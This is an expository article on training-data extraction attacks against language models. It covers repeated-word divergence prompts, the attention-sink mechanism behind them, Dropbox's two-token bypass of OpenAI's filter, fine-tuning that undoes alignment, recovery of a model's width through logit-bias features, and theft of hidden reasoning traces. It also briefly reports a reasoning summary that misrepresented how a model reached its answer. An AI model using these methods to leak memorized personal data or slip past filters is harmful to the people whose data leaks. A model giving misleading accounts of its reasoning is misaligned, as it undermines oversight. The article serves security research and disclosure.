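The 75% figure is a poor estimate of how much of its training data the instruct model had memorized overall, because the researchers chose passages they already knew the chat model could produce. The instruct model is also only a substitute for the base model. Llama 2 allows a more direct comparison, because Meta released both its base and chat versions. In the conference version of the paper, Nasr and colleagues gave each model 1,000 short snippets from Wikipedia. Memorized text made up 4.11% of the largest base model's output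 and none of the chat model's. Some memorized text came back when the researchers trained the chat model further, so alignment had not erased all of it.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B on books. Cooper rejects that paper's main measure of memorization, partly because it counts matches as short as five words, but agrees that further training can reveal hidden memorized text. The dispute is over how much text such experiments have really recovered.

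### Why repetition makes a model diverge

In the 2023 experiments, only single-token words made ChatGPT diverge. When the researchers used a word of several tokens, ChatGPT either kept repeating it or replied that doing so would not be productive.

OpenAI did not reveal the probabilities that gpt-3.5-turbo assigned to each token, so the researchers studied this difference in the instruct model, using 40 words. After the model had repeated a single-token word about 250 times, the probability that it would repeat the word again dropped rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. However, in *Bye Bye Bye*, a report from the file-storage company Dropbox, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge with repeated two-token strings.

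Nasr and colleagues suggested that the attack works because of how developers prepare training data. Developers join many documents into one long sequence, with a special end-of-text marker between them. The documents are usually unrelated, so the model learns to ignore everything before the marker when it predicts what comes next. If users could insert this marker, ChatGPT might ignore its instructions and start a new document, as a base model would. OpenAI prevents users from entering it, but the researchers suspected that repeating a word many times has a similar effect.

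They looked for signs of this in LLaMA 7B, an open model that also diverges. As a token was repeated, the model's internal representation of it grew more like that of the beginning-of-text marker. Ordinary text did not have this effect.

The hypothesis doesn't explain the whole result. LLaMA 7B diverged without producing training data. In the conference version, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 open models and found that all of them diverged, OPT 1.3B 32.3% of the time and Pythia 1.4B 85.3%. The models rarely moved on to memorized text. LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14% of cases, and two Pythia models in less than 0.05%. ChatGPT produced three times as much memorized text under attack as the instruct model did with ordinary prompts. If repetition merely made ChatGPT behave like a base model again, those two rates would probably be closer.

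### Attention sinks and a proposed repair

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the divergence to particular parts of several open models. Their explanation depends on attention, the process by which a model combines information from different tokens. A model processes text in layers, and in each layer every token receives information from itself and the tokens before it, in proportions that add up to 1.

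Models often give a very large proportion of this attention to the first token, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. It seems to help models write fluently by giving them somewhere to put attention that they do not need elsewhere. In LLaMA 2, the sink forms in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each token draws mainly on tokens different from itself. The first token has nothing before it and can draw only on itself, which gives it a distinctive representation.
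2. In an early layer, one or two neurons respond to this representation by adding very large values to it.
3. Later layers pay heavy attention to the token because of those large values.

The first layer detects a token that has only itself to attend to, rather than the first token as such. A long repetition produces nearly the same situation. After hundreds of copies of "poem", the next copy attends almost entirely to identical tokens, and the average of their identical values is that same value.

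As the repeats accumulate, the words at the start of the prompt have less effect. If there are ten of them and every token receives equal attention, they receive half of the attention after 10 repeats and 1% after 990. Real models do not divide attention equally, but Yona and colleagues proved that as the number of repeats grows, the representation of the last copy still approaches that of the word standing alone. The model then treats the repeated words as first tokens, which disrupts its normal processing.

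To test this, the researchers switched off the neurons that add the large values. The values fell sharply for both the true first token and the repeated ones, which shows that the same neurons produce the large values in each case. The researchers found similar neurons in LLaMA 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. The number of repeats needed to produce a sink ranged from 450 in LLaMA 1 to 4,000 in Llama 3.

This account fits the earlier comparison with the marker at the start of a text. It may also explain why repeating words of several tokens usually failed, since each token could then draw on tokens different from itself. But exact repetition is not always necessary. In LLaMA 2, different parts of the first layer handle different groups of tokens, and two tokens from the same group, such as "Sch" followed by "Com", can cause the same error. Yona and colleagues call this a cluster attack and point out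 that a filter for repeated words would not stop it. They did not measure how much training data it could extract.

They also proposed a small change to the model. For LLaMA 2, it works on one of the neurons that create the sink:

1. While the model reads a prompt, record the neuron's activity at the second token, where there is normally no sink.
2. Give the neuron that same activity at every later token in the prompt.
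3. Keep it there while the model writes its reply, so that no new sink can form.

The first token keeps its sink, which the model needs. In the examples the researchers give, the edited model no longer diverged. They also ran five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning on edited versions of three models. LLaMA 2's scores changed by less than one percentage point. Mistral's fell on all five tests, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. The largest drop was 1.83 points, for LLaMA 1 on a test of truthfulness. The researchers considered these changes negligible.

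The explanation is well supported for LLaMA 2, but Yona and colleagues did not test it on ChatGPT. Some details of the first layer were specific to LLaMA 2, and even in that model, repeating certain words, such as "dust", did not create a sink. The researchers also could not explain why a model that can no longer track its position in the text would start outputting training data. Their main example came from Pythia 12B, which responded to 50 repeats of "as" with a paragraph about 3D printing. The paragraph resembled a page in the training data but did not copy it, so it would not have counted as memorized under the 50-token rule.

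The edit changes the activity of one neuron, so it addresses the model's tendency to diverge but removes no memorized text.

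## The reports to OpenAI and its patches, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI received two reports that repeated words could make its models output memorized text. Nasr and colleagues sent the first in August 2023. Breitenbach and Wood of Dropbox sent the second in January 2024, after finding a way around a filter OpenAI had added since the first report. OpenAI responded to both by blocking prompts, and nothing in either account suggests that it removed memorized text.

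### The first report

Milad Nasr discovered the behavior by accident on 11 July 2023. While working on attacks for an unrelated paper, he saw ChatGPT respond strangely to a prompt that contained "and then say poem poem poem". Neither he nor his colleagues understood why. On 31 July, they compared some of the output with The Pile, a public dataset they later included in their nine-terabyte collection, and found long passages that appeared in both.

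Nasr and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, discussed the repeated-word attack with the company and published on 28 November. They also shared their findings with the makers of the other models they had studied, including Falcon, Mistral, LLaMA and OPT. These developers had less reason to patch quickly, because the attack did not work on any other production model the researchers had tried and people had already downloaded the open models.

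By the time they published, the researchers believed it was safe to share the finding. They thanked OpenAI for its "collaboration in mitigating the vulnerability" but did not describe what the company had done.

### What the embargo could protect

The trigger was public more than six weeks before Nasr noticed it, so the embargo could not keep it secret. BGR's *This bizarre trick broke ChatGPT's computer brain* (2023), published on 26 May, describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT to respond with nothing but the letter A, as many times as it could. After a long run of As, ChatGPT wrote what looked like a French bulldog breeder's web page, including a one-year health guarantee for the puppies. The news site Futurism tried other letters, and D led to guitar chords and song lyrics. BGR's writer tried several letters without success and wondered whether OpenAI had already fixed the problem.

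Dropbox had found the same behavior while checking the security of its products, some of which use OpenAI's models. In April 2023, its engineers found that long repeated strings in a prompt could make the models ignore their instructions and write irrelevant text, and they published this finding that summer. According to Breitenbach and Wood, the team at first took such text for hallucination, meaning something the model had made up. The people who posted about repeated words in early August did not recognize the training data either.

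The embargo therefore protected one fact, that some of the strange text was real. This was worth protecting because someone who saw the bulldog page had no particular reason to think that a phone number in similar output belonged to anyone, or to run the prompt thousands of times in search of more. The paper gave readers that reason, and also revealed which words worked best and how to check the results.

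But anyone could have discovered the secret by pasting a sentence of the output into a search engine. The researchers found it worrying that, as far as they could tell, nobody had noticed the leak in a product with 100 million weekly users. They could not know whether someone had noticed and kept quiet.

Waiting also delayed the paper's warning to other developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive applications "without extreme safeguards". This advice applied whether or not OpenAI patched ChatGPT, and a hospital planning to train a model on patient records could have used it in August. The researchers could perhaps have published a general warning first and kept the prompt secret, but a warning that ChatGPT leaked training data might have led others to the posts about repeated letters.

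### Why a patch may not be a fix

Nasr and colleagues considered their attack fairly easy to block by adding a filter or training ChatGPT to refuse the request. Either measure would patch the exploit but leave both vulnerabilities, memorization and divergence, in place, as the firewall does in their SQL example. The researchers warned that people who are shown an exploit often make the smallest change that stops it.

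The researchers also recommended testing the base model, the aligned model and the complete system with its filters. Tests of the chat model alone had missed nearly all of the memorization, while testing the base model can show what data could leak. However, a flaw in the base model does not necessarily affect the product. Any base model trained on the web can write hate speech, for example, and alignment is partly meant to prevent this. Testing the complete system can show whether known attacks can still extract that memorized data.

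Later results support their argument. In the 2025 version of the study, Nasr and colleagues report that OpenAI had patched their attack but that the underlying problem of divergence remained. They also tried repetitive prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from a family of models that Google released after the first paper came out. Gemini diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens it then produced were copied from training data. For $113, the researchers recovered text from 23 training documents. The leak was much smaller than ChatGPT's, but OpenAI's filter could not protect another company's product. By early 2024, the group had also extracted memorized text from ChatGPT without repeated words, by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's own service.

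A filter is still enough for some harms. When the attack was in the news, the most likely attacker was a curious reader copying a one-sentence prompt, and a filter would stop most such people. A filter can also stop harm caused by the request itself. Dropbox found that a very short prompt could keep OpenAI's servers busy for at least ten minutes. OpenAI can end that harm by rejecting the request or cutting it off, and nothing stored in the weights can make it recur.

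A filter gives less protection to someone whose phone number the model has memorized. The repeated-word attack produced personal details more or less at random, so blocking it makes a stranger less likely to see the number. But the number is still in the weights, and the person depends on OpenAI to block every other prompt that could extract it.

Some harms do not depend on what users can extract. For example, if a court decides that a model's weights contain an unlawful copy of a book, filtering the output does not remove that copy. Organizations that run open models on their own computers also have no filter to protect them unless they build one. Breitenbach and Wood reported that repeated tokens also worked on many popular open models, and warned organizations using them that they would need their own defenses.

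### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's response is hard to reconstruct because the company was publicly silent. CPO Magazine reported after the paper's release that OpenAI had made no public statement about it, and OpenAI did not respond to Engadget's request for comment. Most of what is known about its response comes from researchers, journalists and developers who encountered the changes.

Developers using the API began to receive the error message "Sorry! We've encountered an issue with repetitive patterns in your prompt." The filter rejected the prompt before the model could answer. According to Breitenbach and Wood, it initially looked for repeats of a single token, the form of attack that Nasr and colleagues had described.

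On the ChatGPT website, by contrast, requests to repeat a word forever now produced a warning, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Mezha.Media, relaying the report, said ChatGPT would repeat the word "computer" several dozen times before the warning appeared. This suggests that OpenAI was checking the output as well as the prompt. When Business Insider asked for "computer" forever, ChatGPT instead replied, "I'm sorry, I can't fulfill that request", according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*. A refusal in the chatbot's reply may mean that OpenAI had changed the model's training or instructions, but models also vary in how they answer the same request.

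The headlines about a terms-of-service violation probably overstated the change. The warning was only that the content "may violate our content policy or terms of service". Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* checked the terms and found a ban on "automated or programmatic" data extraction, but none on asking for repeated words. Chakravarti (2023), in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat*, noted that OpenAI had last updated its rules in March, months before the researchers discovered the attack. That ban would cover someone who ran the attack thousands of times with a script, but it is much less clear that it covered a person who typed the request once.

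It is also unclear when the filter took effect. Engadget's *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses* gives the date of the patch as 30 August and attributes this to the researchers, but that is the day they reported the flaw. Breitenbach and Wood contradict themselves. In one passage, they write that OpenAI introduced the filter after the paper's publication. In another, they write that OpenAI had begun filtering "by the time of" its release. The tests that they and others carried out narrow down the possibilities:

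| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Breitenbach and Wood report a prompt to the API containing "dog" 16,000 times | The model answers |
| Shortly after 28 November | Engadget asks ChatGPT to repeat "reply" forever | ChatGPT eventually gives someone's name and Skype ID |
| Early December | 404 Media asks ChatGPT to repeat a word forever | A warning appears |
| 4 January 2024 | Breitenbach and Wood report a prompt to the API containing many repeats of "I" | The API returns an error |

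The API filter therefore probably started between 26 October and 4 January. The researchers' thanks to OpenAI suggest that some protection was in place by 28 November. This could be true despite Engadget's result, because the request to repeat "reply" forever contains the word only once, and a filter that counts repeated tokens in the prompt would not detect it. OpenAI may have added this filter before publication and the check on ChatGPT's output a few days afterwards.

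If so, the embargo ended while one of the simplest versions of the attack still worked. The 90-day rule allows this, but the researchers had described publication as safe, which readers could reasonably have taken to mean that the published prompt would fail.

The filter also blocked people who were not attacking anything. In *openAI API Error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported triggering it while organizing text from web pages. Another was using Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, which sometimes turned faint audio into long strings of "USB-C USB-C USB-C", and the API rejected a request to summarize the transcript. A third traced the error to long stretches of blank space in customers' documents. In *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns*, a developer reported that a simple prompt began to fail after working for some time.

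These complaints suggest how the filter worked. In *Repetitive prompt error 400*, a user found that it rejected a short phrase after about 200 repeats. If the limit for single words was similar, the prompt that Nasr and colleagues typically used, with 50 copies of "poem", would have passed, and OpenAI would have had to stop the attack by checking the output or changing the model. A lower limit would catch more attacks but also reject more faulty transcripts and badly formatted documents. Another developer avoided the error by sending the same work through OpenAI's batch service, which processes large numbers of requests together. This is one person's experience, but it would make sense if OpenAI had added the filter to a particular route to the model and left the model itself unchanged.

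### The second report

Like the furniture shop that rents a model from an AI company, Dropbox could clean up the text its own products sent to OpenAI, but only OpenAI could change the model or the API. In January 2024, Dropbox's engineers found a gap in the new filter during a routine security review.

The filter checked for one token repeated many times, so the engineers tried repeating two. On 8 January, they sent GPT-3.5 a prompt that contained "jq_THREADS" 2,048 times. They had come across this string by chance, and OpenAI's models process it as two tokens, "jq" and "_THREADS". The filter let the prompt through, and GPT-3.5 responded with a description of jq, a data-processing program. Much of the description matched the program's online documentation.

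The next day, they tried GPT-4 with 12,000 copies of "/goto maiden", which is also two tokens. It responded with Genesis 24:16–27. With 13,000 copies, it gave a similar answer that also included verses from 2 Samuel and Esther, then repeated Genesis 24:16 until it ran out of space.

The engineers also noticed that some requests took an extremely long time. On 12 January, they used an eight-token prompt to ask GPT-4 to repeat "poem secret" forever. The connection timed out after ten minutes, when the model had written more than 10,700 tokens. They estimated a full answer might have taken half an hour. An attacker could send many such requests to overload a service or run up the bill of a company paying for the model.

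Dropbox emailed its findings to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days to confirm the problems and deal with them, and it soon confirmed that the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results were training data extraction vulnerabilities. By 29 January, the API was rejecting repeated sequences of several tokens, including "jq_THREADS". OpenAI let Dropbox publish on 19 March, 35 days before the 90 days ended.

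OpenAI did not confirm the slow requests as a bug, but it added a time limit to its servers and a message advising users to ask for shorter answers. A tracking system that recorded only confirmed vulnerabilities would have omitted this lasting improvement.

OpenAI's quick response shows that it did not need 90 days to extend an existing filter. It may have needed longer to write the first one, and it could not remove the memorized text in five days. Once the filter was in place, OpenAI agreed to publication without waiting for the text to be removed.

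### How strong Dropbox's evidence was

Breitenbach and Wood found four passages in GPT-3.5's answer that matched the jq documentation exactly. The passages were 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long, so none reached the 50-token threshold that Nasr and colleagues used.

Dropbox argued that GPT-3.5 was extremely unlikely to match "over 100 sequential" tokens by chance. The four passages total 112 tokens, but they do not form one continuous sequence, because the model changed or left out words between them. The 11-token passage, "jq is a lightweight and flexible command-line JSON processor", is weak evidence on its own, because a model might well describe jq in those words without having memorized them.

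The other passages are more convincing. Two of them are well over 25 tokens, the length of the longest accidental overlap in the earlier study. One of these uses distinctive wording, comparing jq to a tool that lets users "slice and filter and map and transform" data. All four passages also come from the same introduction to jq. GPT-3.5 had very probably memorized much of this text, even though the example would fail the usual 50-token test. That test is meant to prevent false claims across millions of outputs, and it can be too strict for a single answer that someone has compared with its source by hand.

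The repeated string contained the name "jq", which may also have influenced the result. In the earlier attack, repeating "book" had similarly led to passages from novels. The prompt therefore gave GPT-3.5 a strong hint about what to write, though this does not explain how the model could quote the documentation. The documentation was public, so the example revealed nothing private.

The GPT-4 evidence is weaker. The model's answer closely resembled the 2016 text of the English Standard Version, a modern Bible translation, but did not match it exactly, and the same prompt did not always produce the passage. Breitenbach and Wood pointed out that GPT-4 did not reproduce this version when they asked it directly for every known version of Genesis 24:16, which suggests that the repeated phrase brought out something ordinary questions did not. However, the web contains many copies of many translations,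 so GPT-4 could have blended several of them, and it would not be surprising if it had memorized parts of the Bible.

Nasr and colleagues later wrote that their divergence attack had worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4. This is compatible with Dropbox's result because the groups used different prompts. Nasr and colleagues asked for a one-token word, while Dropbox filled the prompt with thousands of copies of a two-token phrase. Dropbox's result shows that GPT-4 could stray from its task and recite a familiar text, but Dropbox did not try to measure whether an attacker could extract private data from GPT-4 on the scale of the first attack.

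OpenAI's confirmation is some additional evidence, since the company could search the real training data and outsiders could not. But the only public account of it comes from Dropbox and does not explain what OpenAI checked. The company may have found the passages in its training data, or it may only have seen that the prompts made its models diverge.

### One vulnerability or two

Breitenbach and Wood describe their discovery both as a "new" vulnerability and as a gap in OpenAI's defense against an old one. The choice of description affects who receives credit, when a disclosure deadline starts and when a vendor can declare a problem solved.

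If the two reports concern a single vulnerability, Nasr and colleagues deserve credit for finding it, and Dropbox for showing that the first patch was incomplete. The record would have stayed open both when OpenAI started filtering single tokens and on 29 January, since the models still contained memorized text and could still diverge. A second 90-day embargo would also be hard to justify, because the vulnerability had been public since November. This reading follows most closely from the distinction Nasr and colleagues drew between a vulnerability and an exploit.

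If there were two vulnerabilities, Dropbox found the second, and OpenAI could reasonably ask for a new 90-day period. Each record could be closed at a definite point, when the API began to reject its prompts. OpenAI could then report that it had fixed both problems, the second in less than a week. But every new prompt that got past the filter would count as a new vulnerability, and a long list of closed records would hide that the same weaknesses caused them all.

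Neither way of counting handles the filter well. OpenAI's filter checked for repeated single tokens but missed repeated pairs, an ordinary mistake in software outside the model. Dropbox found the mistake and OpenAI corrected it, so it makes sense to credit Dropbox and close the record of it on 29 January. Memorization and divergence come from the weights and need separate records. Those records should name each affected model, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have different weights, and stay open until OpenAI changes or withdraws the model.

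This arrangement would also credit the work on divergence more accurately. A Reddit user and Dropbox's engineers had both triggered it earlier, but Nasr and colleagues were the first to show that the resulting text included real training data.

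## Extraction by fine-tuning and through API features, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI could reject prompts full of repeated words without disrupting many customers, since few needed to send them. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers extracted hidden information through features that customers needed. Some recovered text memorized in a model's weights, while others recovered facts about its design or the private reasoning behind its answers. API flaws proved much easier to fix than memorization, but fixing them took away functionality that customers used.

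### Fine-tuning ChatGPT

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. A law firm, for example, might upload a thousand contract summaries in its house style. OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on them, and the firm uses that copy through the API without receiving the weights. OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, the same month it received the first report on repeated words.

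In the 2025 version of their study, Nasr and colleagues used the service to undo alignment by fine-tuning the models to continue whatever text a user entered, as a base model does, instead of replying to it. This took 1,000 examples and cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. They then repeated their earlier test with 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, leaving out anything that had appeared in the fine-tuning examples. The table shows the share of completions that contained at least one memorized passage of 50 tokens.

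| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on text already extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

The highest extraction rates required fine-tuning on passages from the repeated-word attack, which another attacker might not have. Fine-tuning on ordinary documents still raised GPT-3.5's rate about 35-fold, and it also worked on GPT-4, where the group's repeated-word attack had failed. Fine-tuning probably does not recover all memorized text, since the base version of Llama 2 produced such text in 9.64% of completions, far more than the fine-tuned chat version.

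The repeated-word attack produced passages more or less at random, whereas a fine-tuned model could continue a document the attacker chose. When the researchers entered the start of a passage they already knew ChatGPT had memorized, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 supplied the next 50 tokens exactly in over 75% of cases. It did the same for about 4% of excerpts from published books, but that figure is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those books were in the training data. GPT-4 also reproduced parts of several *New York Times* articles.

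This kind of attack requires the attacker to already have part of the document. The book prompts averaged 315 tokens, roughly a page. The attack also exposed fewer personal details than the repeated-word attack. Only three completions from the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4 contained phone numbers or email addresses.

### Why fine-tuning is harder to patch

Nasr and colleagues expected this attack to be harder to stop "without significant changes to finetuning APIs". A prompt filter has little to detect because the prompts are ordinary snippets of text. The fine-tuning examples can also be ordinary documents, so a check for dangerous material would probably pass them.

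OpenAI could refuse fine-tuning examples that teach a model to continue text, but a company building a writing tool may want to use such examples. It could also offer fine-tuning only to approved customers. At the time of the study, only a limited group of researchers could fine-tune GPT-4, which excluded casual attackers but also small businesses with legitimate uses for it.

The researchers developed their attacks in late 2023 and early 2024 but do not say when they told OpenAI about the fine-tuning attack. OpenAI evidently knew about the work, since it gave them free credits and access to GPT-4 fine-tuning. The paper mentions no change to the fine-tuning service.

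The paper mentions no patch from Google either, although Gemini 1.5 Pro had also diverged and leaked a little training text. The researchers found 23 training documents at a cost of about $5 each, compared with less than a cent for each passage from ChatGPT, so collecting Gemini's training data at random would be a poor use of money. Still, Google could easily have known about divergence before it released Gemini, since many of the study's authors worked at Google DeepMind.

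### Whole books from fine-tuned models

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* applied fine-tuning to newer models and longer texts. The researchers trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task that a commercial writing assistant might perform. They tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The prompts contained only a summary, whereas earlier attacks on books had usually supplied some of the original text.

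Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a book. Afterwards, the longest passage from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, and this worked about as well. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories yielded almost no long passages. The models had probably seen Woolf's novels in pre-training but not the machine-written stories, so fine-tuning on familiar text seems to make other memorized text easier to extract. A vendor therefore could not solve the problem by rejecting copyrighted books as fine-tuning examples.

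The paper's best-known result is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper rejected this measure because it counts five-word matches, and it also combines 100 attempts at each passage. The paper's breakdown allows a stricter count. Models fine-tuned on a different author covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words fell in runs of at least 50 words, so these longer runs made up about 3% of a typical book.

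In the worst cases under this stricter test, GPT-4o still reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of at least 50 words.

Gemini had a safeguard that fine-tuning did not remove. It sometimes returned an empty reply with a code identifying the book it was about to reproduce. Such a filter checks the output, so it can work however a customer has changed the model. It blocked some passages from *Sapiens*, but Gemini still reproduced 41.6% of the book in long runs. A harmless request that triggers the filter also gets an empty reply.

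The researchers withheld their fine-tuned models and the extracted text. They call their publication responsible disclosure, but their ethics statement does not mention a report to any of the three vendors.

### Reading a model's width from its scores

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted some of the weights themselves. They targeted the last layer, which turns a model's internal summary of the text into a score for every token it could write next. The summary is a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Companies often keep the width secret because it gives a clue to the model's total size.

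The attack is possible because the model's width is much smaller than the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The LLaMA models, for instance, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Consider a tiny model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four words. Its last layer is this matrix:

| Word | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 |
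| sat | 1 | 1 |
| ran | 2 | −1 |

To score a word, the model multiplies each number in its summary by the matching weight and adds the results. If the summary is (3, 1), the score for "ran" is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Three prompts might give these scores:

| Summary (hidden) | cat | dog | sat | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

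An outsider sees only the four columns of scores. The third row is twice the first row minus the second, so it contains nothing new. Every further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows, because two hidden numbers determine all four scores. The outsider can conclude that the width is two without seeing the weights or the summaries.

In general, let W be the last layer, with one row per token and h columns, where h is the width. Let H contain the summaries for many prompts, one in each column. The table of scores is then Q = WH. The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. It is at most h, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals h.

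Computers round their results, so the columns of a real model are never exact mixtures. The researchers therefore looked for the point where additional columns contributed almost nothing beyond rounding error. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave an estimate of 2,047.

An outsider can also learn most of what there is to know about W from the scores, by recovering WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix. The outsider cannot identify G because multiplying W by G and every summary by the inverse of G leaves the scores unchanged.

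### What the attack cost and what the vendors changed

No production API returned the full table of scores. OpenAI's API did report the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these two features, Carlini and colleagues could work out the remaining scores. They tested five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024:

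| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission beforehand and confirmed that all five widths were correct. At its request, the researchers did not publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data they had extracted. The APIs for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 offered similar features.

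The researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not. They don't say when, but they published in March 2024, after protections were in place. Another group had independently found the same flaw by then, so a long embargo might not have kept it secret.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper does not detail each company's changes, but compares them to the defenses it recommends. One of these defenses is to stop customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same request. Another is to replace score adjustment with a list of forbidden tokens, which gives developers less control when, for example, they need to keep a model's output within a required format.

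Some risk remained wherever customers could still adjust scores, because the researchers showed that they could recover the scores without seeing any probabilities, at roughly ten times the cost. A company would have to redesign the last layer to remove the underlying cause, which would make the model less efficient. Companies have little reason to do this, because a narrow last layer harms nobody unless the API returns enough scores to measure it. Even when an API did return enough, the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences.

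### Hidden reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies usually show customers only a summary, partly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. But many programs that use an API store the conversation themselves, so the company sends them the full reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they return with their next request.

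In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted these blocks even when they came from a different conversation or another customer's account (Green, 2026, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*). Each company was probably using a single key for all its customers. In one test, a social security number from the hidden reasoning in one account appeared in a conversation on another.

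Green could not reliably make the models reveal secrets this way, but reported the finding through OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounty programmes. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the result. Anthropic saw no security implications, though it said it might change its advice to developers. Green then published the finding.

Green had found a vulnerability but no damaging exploit for it. In August, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) described one in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, which they used to recover hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They could not check the recovered text against the original, but on 120 programming problems its length closely matched the amount of reasoning the companies had billed for.

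The flaw also exposed other people's secrets. Developers often post records of their work with AI agents online, including encrypted blocks that the developers themselves cannot read. The researchers decoded 315,320 such blocks and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. Much of the personal information belonged to people invented for benchmarks, but real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

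Some of these secrets appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. When a user asked an agent to remove private details before sharing a session, the agent sometimes listed those details in its hidden reasoning. The user could therefore publish the information they had tried to delete. These secrets came from the users' own sessions, so retraining the model on cleaner data would not have prevented the leaks.

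Panfilov and colleagues reported the attacks to the affected model companies, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The model companies acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. The researchers had run their tests in early July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, an organized effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning also dated back to the first week of July. Keeping the research private until August therefore could not have kept every attacker away.

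### A gap in the August repair

OpenAI's repair was incomplete, like its first filter for repeated words. Long conversations can exceed what a model can process at once, so the API offers compaction, which condenses the earlier part into another encrypted item. In August, the security company Xint found that compaction could also expose hidden reasoning. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier changes had stopped customers from passing reasoning between models but had not covered compaction.

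OpenAI confirmed the flaw, paid Xint $6,000 and deployed a fix on 23 October without describing it publicly. Xint published three days later. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes the flaw as having allowed large-scale distillation. Xint demonstrated the leak but not distillation, since it did not report training a model on the reasoning it extracted.

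In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security, smaller models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). The post discusses OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, which describes combining model training, safeguards and account enforcement. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

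One drawback of the added protection is that if a customer edits an earlier message, the API now discards the reasoning that followed it. O'Shei also objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. The summaries are an imperfect substitute. Panfilov and colleagues found a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 recognized a competition problem and stated the answer before trying to solve it, but the summary described an orderly solution.

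Companies could instead keep all reasoning on their own servers and give customers only a random reference number. This would protect the blocks from outsiders, but it would require more storage and a more complicated API. It would also require companies to retain data that some customers don't want them to keep. The model would still have to process its earlier reasoning to continue, so a user might get the model to repeat it.

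### The repairs compared

In the table, "none reported" means that the researchers who found the flaw described no change by the vendor in response.

| Case | Location of the cause | Fix | Cost of the fix to users | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Memorized text in the weights, reached through the fine-tuning service | None reported | None yet, but limits on fine-tuning would affect legitimate customers | The memorized text and a way to reach it |
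| Divergence in Gemini 1.5 Pro | The weights | None reported | None | Memorization and divergence |
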